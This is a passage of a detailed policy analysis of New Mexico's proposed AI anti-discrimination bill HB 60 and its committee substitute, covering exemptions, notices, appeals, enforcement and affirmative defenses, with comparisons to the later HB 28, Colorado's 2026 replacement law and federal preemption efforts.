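Several agencies expected this work to cost money. Curry and Thackaberry predicted higher contract costs for the Health Care Authority, and Clack thought the technology department might need another employee to handle notices and assessments. In an *Agency Bill Analysis* for the Economic Development Department, Sackett (2025) warned that businesses might not offer their services in New Mexico if they found the requirements too burdensome. Hilla nevertheless put the cost to state agencies at "indeterminate but minimal."

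Section 6 exempted some small deployers from the assessments, the record-keeping and the one-time review. Under the substitute, all of these conditions had to hold:

- the deployer's use of the system affects fewer than 50 consumers;
- the deployer does not train the system on its own data;
- it uses the system only for the uses that the developer has disclosed as intended;
- it makes any impact assessment that the developer has provided available to consumers;
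- the system continues to learn from data other than the deployer's own.

In the New Mexico Legislature's introduced bill, the first condition was that the deployer employed fewer than 50 full-time employees. The other four were the same. Variants of the invented property manager show what the committee's change would have done, assuming that the manager met the other conditions except where the table says otherwise:

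| Property manager | Introduced bill | Committee substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 60 employees, 400 applicants | Must assess | Must assess |
| 12 employees, 400 applicants | Exempt | Must assess |
| 60 employees, 40 applicants | Must assess | Exempt |
| 12 employees, 40 applicants | Exempt | Exempt |
| 12 employees, 40 applicants, score no longer learning | Must assess | Must assess |

The new test would have hurt businesses with few employees and many customers, such as a small rental agency or an online lender, and helped large organizations that used AI on only a few New Mexicans. Because "consumer" meant a resident of the state, a national company with 40 applicants in New Mexico and 10,000 elsewhere could have qualified. The new test fits the bill's purpose better, since the harm a biased score can do depends on how many people it affects, not on how many people the company employs. But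 the firms it would have hurt were the ones business groups most wanted to protect. In *US Chamber HB 60 1 30 25*, a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2025) had already complained that the introduced bill gave small businesses acting in good faith too little relief from liability.

The new condition set no period for counting the 50 consumers, so a landlord with 40 applicants a year might have lost the exemption in the second year. It also did not define whom a system "impacts," so the manager with 400 applicants might have argued that the score affected only the one applicant who was rejected. The better reading counts everyone the system scored, because an approval is also a decision about housing.

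Read literally, the last condition would, oddly, have denied the exemption to a landlord whose scoring model had stopped learning, even though a fixed model is easier to test and its behavior does not drift. The drafters probably meant to exclude only systems that learn from the deployer's own data. Colorado's act had the same flaw. Curry and Thackaberry reported that the Health Care Authority's lawyers asked for a definition of "continued learning," but the committee did not add one.

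Mendez and Bedeaux both read the bill as exempting only deployers that have fewer than 50 employees and do not train the system on their own data. The word "and" in the bill supports them. Hilla's fiscal report presents meeting either condition as enough, which would have let a hospital chain with thousands of employees avoid assessments by leaving the training to its vendor.

An exempt landlord would still have needed a risk management policy, a website summary and all the notices to applicants. Colorado's exemption covered the policy and the website summary as well as the assessment.

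### Notices before and after a decision

The website summary would have had to describe the types of high-risk systems the manager was using and how it managed the discrimination risks of each. It would also have had to explain in detail the kinds, amount and sources of the information the manager collected and used. This could have covered everything the manager collected about its tenants, because the requirement was not limited to information for the score. The manager would have had to update the summary every year and whenever it deployed a new high-risk system.

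Section 8 would also have required the manager to notify each of the 400 applicants directly before using the score. The notice had to state that the score would make the decision or be a substantial factor in it, describe the score and its purpose, identify the decision, and tell the applicant how to contact the manager and find the website summary. The committee added a second notice requirement in Section 10, to tell the consumer about the system and its role before deploying it. One well-written notice could presumably have met both requirements and, if the manager also used a chatbot, the separate duty to tell people when they are interacting with an AI.

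The bill did not specify how long before the decision the notice had to come, and it gave the applicant no right to refuse the score. An applicant who objected could have asked the manager for an exception or looked for another apartment.

After rejecting the applicant on June 12, the manager would have had to provide a statement of:

- the principal reason or reasons for the decision;
- the degree and manner in which the score contributed to it;
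- the source and type of the data that the score processed.

An applicant who got the apartment but had to pay a higher deposit would probably have been entitled to a statement too, because the bill also covered decisions about cost.

All these notices would have had to be in plain language, accessible to people with disabilities, and in every language the manager ordinarily used with consumers. A company that advertised in English and Spanish would have needed both. The Health Care Authority's lawyers also wanted notices in the language of the person appealing, if the deployer had used it with that person before. This change could have helped an applicant whom a leasing agent had shown around in Navajo, but the substitute did not adopt it.

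Ogletree Deakins reports that Colorado's 2026 law kept the notices from the state's earlier model but dropped risk management programs and impact assessments. The law instead requires a notice before use and a disclosure after an adverse outcome, and gives consumers a limited set of rights. According to Hilla, Sandia National Laboratories had suggested a similar focus on transparency for New Mexico's bill, with disclosure of AI use and liability for the person who used it to decide.

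### Correction, appeal and human review

If the rejected applicant's score was low because the vendor had confused the applicant with an evicted tenant of the same name, Section 8 would have given the applicant a chance to correct the record. But the statement would have needed to give only the source and type of the data, such as "eviction records from county courts," and the bill created no express right to see the record. Colorado's new law lets consumers request their personal data, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

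After correcting the record, the applicant would have had to appeal separately to require the manager to reconsider. Williams, writing for EPIC, praised the bill's "meaningful consumer rights to explanation and appeal," but the bill gave few details about appeals. It set no deadline for deciding them and did not require the manager to hold the apartment in the meantime, so an applicant could have won after someone else had moved in.

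An appeal had to "allow for human review" if that was "technically feasible." Bedeaux's summary overstates this by saying a human would review the consequential decisions themselves, when the provision applied only to appeals. The Health Care Authority's lawyers wanted the bill to require human review instead of allowing it, but the committee kept the wording. Under that wording, a company could arguably have let software decide every appeal unless the applicant asked for a person.

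Human review of a rental application would probably always be technically feasible, since an employee can read the file. A company with thousands of appeals might find review expensive, but that would not make it technically infeasible. On this point New Mexico's bill was stricter than Colorado's 2026 law, which, according to Lowenstein Sandler, requires a deployer to offer human review only if it is "commercially reasonable." Colorado's law is stricter in requiring that the review be "meaningful." An employee might have satisfied New Mexico's bill by looking at the same score and confirming the rejection.

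The committee narrowed the grounds for refusing an appeal. The introduced bill, following Colorado, allowed a refusal when an appeal was "not in the best interest of the consumer," such as when a delay would be dangerous. A company could have used that wording to refuse an appeal because it thought the applicant would lose. The committee's substitute allowed a refusal only when an appeal might endanger the consumer's life or safety. A hospital might have relied on this exception when a patient needed immediate treatment, but a property manager almost never could have.

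### Whether opaque systems could be explained

Leakakos thought the bill might rule out "black-box" systems, or leave the state to work out how to treat systems with different levels of explainability. Leakakos raised this concern about investigations after a report of bias, but it applies more strongly to the statement Section 8 would have required after every adverse decision.

Two parts of that statement would have been fairly easy to write. If the vendor had disclosed the source and type of the data, the manager could have reported them without understanding the model. It could also have described its own procedure, for example by explaining that the score made up half of each applicant's rating.

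The "principal reason or reasons" would have been harder to give. The bill did not settle whether the manager could simply write "your score was 540 and we require 600" or had to explain why the score was 540, which would have required the vendor's help. If stating the score were enough, even the most opaque model would have passed, and the applicant would have learned almost nothing. Requiring an explanation of the score suits the bill's purpose better, because an applicant who does not know that an eviction record lowered the score has little reason to check whether the record is right.

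Vendors can often find such reasons by running the model again with one fact changed, even if they don't understand the whole model. If deleting the eviction raised the score from 540 to 640, the eviction would be a good candidate for the principal reason. The method can fail when the score depends on a combination of facts. If either an eviction or a string of late payments is enough to keep the score at 540, deleting only one changes nothing, and the test wrongly suggests that neither mattered.

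Section 8 made no exception for systems that nobody could explain. The allowance for what a deployer reasonably knew applied only to impact assessments. On the stricter reading, a manager that could not get reasons from its vendor would have violated the act whenever it rejected someone because of the score. Leakakos was therefore partly right, because the bill would have made opaque systems risky to rely on, though it would not have banned them.

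Consumer Reports saw the same opacity as a reason to pass the bill. It cited a resume-screening program that had identified playing high school lacrosse and being named Jared as the best predictors of job performance. An honest statement of reasons would have revealed that the program relied on those traits.

Another of its examples shows the limits of individual explanations. Hospitals used an algorithm to choose patients for additional care, but it predicted who would spend the most on care instead of who would become sickest, and independent researchers found it biased against Black patients. A patient given the explanation "low predicted need" could not have detected the bias, because it shows up only across many patients. The bill gave patients no right to see the hospital's impact assessment.

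### Reports and records for the Department

A deployer that discovered that a high-risk system had caused algorithmic discrimination would have had to notify the Department "as expeditiously as possible," and within 90 days. Developers would have had to report discrimination that was "reasonably likely," but deployers would have had to report only discrimination they had discovered. Since the bill defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful, a report could have amounted to an admission that the deployer's own decisions had broken the law. This would have given deployers a reason not to look closely for discrimination, although the annual assessment would have made it harder to remain unaware of it. Section 9 would not have required deployers to tell the people who had been harmed.

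The Department could also have requested a deployer's risk management policy, impact assessments and other records at any time, and the deployer would have had 90 days to submit them. The bill required submission only on request, although Sackett's analysis states that deployers had to submit the policy and assessments even without one. The records included anything the deployer had "received" under the act, so the Department could have obtained the vendor's documentation from the property manager as well as from the vendor.

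Deployers could have withheld the same kinds of information as developers, and anything they did submit would have been exempt from public-records requests. The exemption did not expressly cover copies of those submissions that a public university or state agency kept in its own files.

The committee also seems to have made a drafting mistake in Section 9. Under the introduced bill, deployers could submit a document without waiving attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. The substitute replaced that paragraph with a copy of the one in Section 4, which covers only developers' documents. A property manager whose impact assessment contained its lawyer's advice would have had to remove the advice before submitting the assessment or risk losing the privilege.

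## How the bill would have been enforced, and what became of its provisions

Section 13 of the committee substitute for HB 60 provided three ways to enforce these duties. The Department could sue, a consumer could sue for a limited set of remedies, and a violation counted as an unfair practice under the state's general consumer protection statute, the Unfair Practices Act. The bill itself contained no fines or damages, so any fines or damages would have come from that act.

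### Suits by the Department and by consumers

Section 13 gave the Department "authority to enforce" the act in district court but did not list what a court could order in those cases. Consumers could seek declaratory relief (a formal ruling that the defendant broke the law) or injunctive relief (an order to do something or to stop), as well as attorney fees.

The applicant whom the property manager rejected on June 12 could have asked a judge to order a proper statement of reasons, a chance to correct the record and an appeal. The applicant could not have used such a suit to recover the extra rent paid for another apartment. But the right to sue covered any "violation of that act," which, read literally, would have let a resident sue over a missing impact assessment even though residents had no right to read those assessments.

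### Damages and penalties under the Unfair Practices Act

The older statute provides much broader remedies. Under the text in NMOneSource's *Trade Practices and Regulations*, the state's official annotated code, the attorney general can seek an injunction and restitution. Willful violations currently carry a penalty of up to $5,000 each, according to Counsel Stack's *Civil penalty* (2026). Courts require proof of a culpable state of mind to find a violation willful, according to the notes in Justia's *2019 New Mexico Statutes* (2019). If a court had counted every missing notice separately, a property manager who deliberately skipped all 400 could have owed up to $2 million for a single year. A manager who forgot to send them would probably have owed no penalty.

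A private plaintiff who loses money or property can recover actual damages or $100, whichever is greater. For willful conduct, the court can award up to three times the actual damages or $300, whichever is greater. A plaintiff who wins also recovers attorney fees.

It is less certain that HB 60 would have opened these private remedies, partly because of its wording. The Unfair Practices Act outlaws "unfair or deceptive trade practices and unconscionable trade practices," as Counsel Stack's *Unfair or deceptive and unconscionable trade practices* shows, while HB 60 called a violation "an unfair practice." A court would probably have overlooked the mismatch, because otherwise the provision would have had no effect.

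A more serious problem was that people rejected outright by an AI system would have had the weakest claim to damages. According to NMOneSource's notes, the state Court of Appeals held in *Vigil v. Taintor* (2020) that only buyers of goods or services have standing under the Unfair Practices Act. A tenant who paid a higher deposit because of a biased score has bought something, but a rejected job applicant has not. A rejected rental applicant might have had to rely on an application fee to show that they were a buyer.

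Defendants could also have argued that legislators who expressly limited consumers to declaratory and injunctive relief did not mean to give them damages through another statute. Consumers could have answered that Section 13 preserved every other remedy. HB 60 would very likely have let the attorney general seek civil penalties and restitution, but consumers would have needed a favorable court ruling to recover damages.

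The Unfair Practices Act exempts conduct that a regulator has expressly permitted, but general state supervision of an insurer does not qualify. In *Truong v. Allstate*, policyholders alleged that the company had programmed its claims software to underpay them. The New Mexico Supreme Court held in 2010 that the exemption did not apply because the state's insurance regulator had never specifically approved the software, NMOneSource reports. Some people could therefore sue over automated decisions even without HB 60.

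### The timetable and the 90-day cure period

Most of the enforcement dates depended on when the Department issued its rules. If it had done so on the last permitted day, the schedule would have been:

| Date | What would have happened |
|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | The act takes effect, and companies and public bodies must begin to comply |
| January 1, 2027 | The Department issues its rules, and it and consumers gain the right to enforce the act |
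| May 1, 2027 | Deployers review their high-risk systems for discrimination, 120 days after the rules |
| January 1, 2028 | The affirmative defense ends, one year after the rules |

Bedeaux's summary of the substitute gives the effective date as June 1, 2026, in one place, but the date in the bill is July 1. The introduced bill set a fixed date of March 1, 2027, for the review of systems. In the substitute, that date would have moved if the Department had been early or late.

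The substitute also added a cure procedure that is hard to reconcile with this schedule. Before the rules came out, the Department would have had to send a company it planned to sue a detailed notice of the violation and how to fix it. The company would then have had 90 days to prove it had fixed the violation. If it received the notice on July 1, 2026, it would have had until September 29, and the Department could have sued from September 30. But Section 13 let the Department enforce the act only "upon the promulgation of rules," so it is unclear how the Department could have sued in September.

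The cure procedure can be read as applying to suits under the Unfair Practices Act, because the sentence that allowed enforcement under that statute did not mention the rules. On this reading, the attorney general could have sued under that statute from July 2026, after giving the 90-day notice. A defendant could still have objected that this defeats the purpose of waiting for rules, but it gives every provision some effect. That makes it a better reading than treating the cure procedure as a mistake that would never have applied, or as an implied power for the Department to sue early.

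Companies would have had good reason to object to an early suit, because their risk management policies would have had to meet standards that the Department had not yet written, and their reports of discrimination would have had to use a form that it had not yet prescribed. But if the Department had missed its deadline, consumers' right to sue under Section 13 would have been delayed too.

### The affirmative defenses

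The introduced bill would have given companies an affirmative defense, which defeats liability even if the violation occurred but which the defendant has to prove. A company would have had to show that it discovered and cured the violation through feedback it encouraged, an internal review or adversarial testing (deliberately trying to provoke bad outputs). It would also have had to show that it complied with a risk management framework the Department had designated by rule. The bill set no deadline for the cure and no expiration date for the defense.

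The substitute kept the defense for only one year after the rules and required much more. The bill joined these five conditions with "and":

1. The company discovers the violation through adversarial testing, simulated attacks ("red teaming") or an internal review.
2. It reports the violation to the Department and cures it within seven days of the violation.
3. It complies with a risk management framework that the Department has designated.
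4. The deployer depends on the developer's documentation to resolve the violation and has met the impact assessment's requirements on discrimination risks.
5. The company did not intend the violation, which affected fewer than 100 consumers, and reasonable diligence could not have revealed it.

The seven days would have run from the violation, not from its discovery. The property manager with 400 applicants a year scores about eight a week, far too few to reveal a gap in approval rates between ethnic groups before the deadline passed.

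A missing notice would have been easier to spot within a week, but the fifth condition would then have been hard to meet. The company would have had to find the violation through its own testing or review and also prove that reasonable diligence could not have found it. It could have done both only if it was unusually thorough or lucky.

The fourth condition makes the defense especially awkward for developers because it concerns "the deployer." A vendor could perhaps have met it by proving that a landlord relied on its documentation and had assessed the risks properly, but the defense would then have depended on the customer's conduct. A developer that gave no notice on a public chatbot might have had no deployer to cite.

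Still, a developer could conceivably have met all five conditions. Suppose a vendor updates its score on Monday, and an exceptionally demanding test reveals a defect on Wednesday. By Friday, the vendor has supplied new documentation and reported the defect to the Department, and the one landlord using the update has corrected its decisions. The defect affected only eight applicants, and both companies had otherwise complied. If the vendor had dozens of customers, the defect would probably have affected more than 100 consumers before Wednesday.

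The drafters may have meant some of the conditions as alternatives, but replacing "and" with "or" would have let compliance with a designated framework alone excuse any violation. Bedeaux also read the bill as requiring all five conditions.

Both versions of the defense applied only to actions by the Department, not to consumers' suits, though Bedeaux's statement that violators would eventually lose the defense "in a civil action" could suggest otherwise. A company that fixed a problem within the week could still have faced a consumer's suit, but the judge might have had little left to order.

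### The dispute over private suits and costs

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected most strongly to letting consumers sue. In the Chamber's letter, Richards wrote that private rights of action had "a long track record of abuse, particularly against small businesses." The limited relief in Section 13 weakens this objection, since a plaintiff could not have demanded large damages under that section.

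Attorney fees could still have made small disputes expensive. NMOneSource's notes describe a case under the Unfair Practices Act in which the plaintiff recovered $5,200 and the court awarded about $39,600 in fees. A landlord facing similar fees might have settled a doubtful claim. The objection would have been stronger if courts had allowed damages through the Unfair Practices Act.

Richards also argued that nobody had analyzed where existing New Mexico law already applied, and that the bill would add to a "growing patchwork" of state laws. The first argument has some merit, because HB 60 covered only discrimination that was already unlawful. But existing discrimination law does not give a rejected tenant the notices and explanations that would make a biased score easier to detect. The patchwork argument was fairly weak in January 2025, because HB 60 copied much of Colorado's law, but it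 became stronger in 2026, when Colorado abandoned the parts the bill had copied.

The Chamber's figures are of little use for estimating the bill's likely cost. Richards cited a finding that 98% of small businesses use tools that are "in some way AI-enabled," but most such tools do not decide who gets a job or a loan. Sackett, writing for the Economic Development Department, predicted that the bill would raise costs and hinder innovation, and warned that developers might choose not to locate in the state. The analysis included no estimate of the costs or of how many companies would leave. Sackett also found it unclear how the bill would affect companies that sell only to other businesses. The bill was reasonably clear on that point, since most of a developer's duties concerned the information it gave to business customers.

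Supporters saw private lawsuits as a way to enforce the new rights. EPIC welcomed a right for residents "to hold companies accountable in court" if AI harmed them. Without the right to sue, a rejected applicant who never received an explanation would have had to persuade the Department to take the case.

The Department might not have had the staff to take many cases. Mendez noted that the Department would have to write the rules, administer them and enforce the act, and that the bill did not address how to pay for this. The Department planned to assess the cost in time for its fiscal year 2027 budget, which began on the day the act would have taken effect. The substitute then added to the work by requiring the Department to consult AI experts, academic researchers, civil rights groups, developers, deployers, labor unions and consumer organizations. Private suits would have made enforcement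 less dependent on the Department's budget, but only after the Department had finished the rules.

### Chandler's narrower bill in 2026

In 2025 Chandler told the Daily Lobo that HB 60 was not a "message bill" and promised to try to keep it moving, according to TCAI. Chandler does not appear to have explained publicly why it stalled. The bill that Chandler filed for the 2026 session, House Bill 28, kept the rights of individuals and dropped nearly all the compliance work. The text of the New Mexico Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026) compares with HB 60's substitute as follows:

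| Subject | HB 60, committee substitute | HB 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before a decision | Required | Required, and must identify the AI product |
| Reasons for an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the system's role and the data used | The same, plus the facts that most influenced the decision and the level of human oversight |
| Correction of personal data | Required | Required |
| Appeal | Human review if technically feasible, with an exception for danger to life or safety | Human review of every appeal, with no exception |
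| Duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Developer documentation and risk-incident reports | Required | Dropped |
| Risk policies, impact assessments and website summaries | Required, with an exemption from assessments for some small deployers | Dropped |
| Notice that a person is dealing with AI | Any system meant to interact with consumers | Companion products only |
| Cure period and affirmative defense | Both, for limited periods | Neither |

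HB 28 required more specific explanations than HB 60. A landlord could no longer have written only "your score was 540 and we require 600," because the statement would have had to give the specific facts about the applicant that mattered most. If an old eviction had lowered the score, the landlord would have had to say so.

The new bill would also have covered some systems that HB 60 left out, because it dropped the "high-risk" category and the list of excluded technologies. For example, it would have covered anti-fraud software that caused a landlord to reject an applicant. It also dropped the special treatment for banks and federal contractors and the exemption for trade secrets.

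The companion products were chatbots designed to sustain a long-term, emotionally engaging relationship with a user. Each session had to begin with a notice that the product was AI. The notice had to stay visible in text conversations and be repeated at least every 30 minutes in other formats. The product could not claim to be human or misrepresent its professional certifications.

Enforcement would have been simpler under HB 28. The Department could have acted as soon as the law took effect, without writing rules first. Consumers could still have sought declaratory or injunctive relief and attorney fees. HB 28 called a violation "an unfair or deceptive trade practice," the wording used in the Unfair Practices Act. The heading of the enforcement section still included "opportunity to cure," but the text did not provide one.

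HB 60 had protected any resident, but HB 28 defined a "consumer" as a user or recipient of goods or services "for whom consequential decisions are made." This definition might have excluded job applicants, who are not obviously recipients of goods or services. It might also have excluded someone who talked to a companion chatbot every night, because the chatbot made no decisions about jobs, loans or housing.

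HB 28 did not get far enough for legislators to fix this. It went to a House committee on January 5, 2026, and on January 21 the House recorded it as "not printed" and postponed it indefinitely, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026). LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act* (2026) shows the same outcome. The bill may have failed so quickly because the state constitution largely limits the short sessions in even-numbered years to the budget and subjects the governor chooses.

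### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado moved in the same direction four months later. Its 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. In April, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, CFO Dive reports. On April 27, a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing the law while the case continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

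Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. The Senate approved the final version 34–1 on May 12, and the governor signed it two days later, according to the Colorado General Assembly's record. The 2024 law will therefore never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement removes every reference to algorithmic discrimination, along with the duty of care and the assessments. HB 60 also used the term "algorithmic discrimination" and would have been open to a similar challenge, although the temporary order did not settle whether the term was too vague.

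The new duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The law relies on notices, explanations, correction and human review, as HB 28 does. Unlike HB 28, it still requires developers to give their customers technical documentation, including intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Deployers have 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the system's role in it.

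Colorado's enforcement provisions are easier on companies than those in either of Chandler's bills. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, because the law creates no new private right of action. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. HB 60's procedure for fixing violations would have ended when the rules came out, at most six months after the act took effect. People can still sue in Colorado under existing discrimination law, and the new statute sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers.

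### Federal limits and plans for 2027

Congress has considered overriding state AI laws several times. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium on enforcing them, a vote Matsui (2025) cited in a letter to congressional leaders opposing another attempt. On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that set a national policy of minimizing burdensome state rules.

Pardo (2026) warned in the New Mexico technology department's analysis of HB 28 that the federal government might consider the bill's notice and appeal requirements "onerous," challenge them in court and restrict the state's funding. The threat to funding could discourage legislators from passing such a bill, even though an executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law.

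In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to replace state AI rules with uniform federal ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). Two drafts followed. The first, from Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D), appeared in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* quotes the draft as barring state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That wording might have blocked some of HB 60's duties for developers, but probably not a landlord's duty to explain a rejection.

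A Senate draft in September would go further on safety by imposing a duty of care on AI companies and letting the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would also override state AI laws. Both were still proposals then, so New Mexico remained free to pass a law like HB 60, though Congress could later override it.

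New Mexico's other AI bills of 2026 mostly addressed different harms. BillTrack50's *Chatbot Safety Act* (2026) reports that a bill on companion chatbots died on February 19. Attorney General Raúl Torrez backed House Bill 141, the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, after police arrested a man accused of using AI to turn innocent photographs into sexual images. The House postponed the bill indefinitely, according to LegiList's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2026).

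*New Mexico AI Laws and Regulation (2026)* (2026), a guide from the legal information website Recording Law, predicts that HB 141 will return in the 60-day session of 2027 but cites no official announcement. No New Mexico official appears to have announced a new version of HB 60 or HB 28 for that session.
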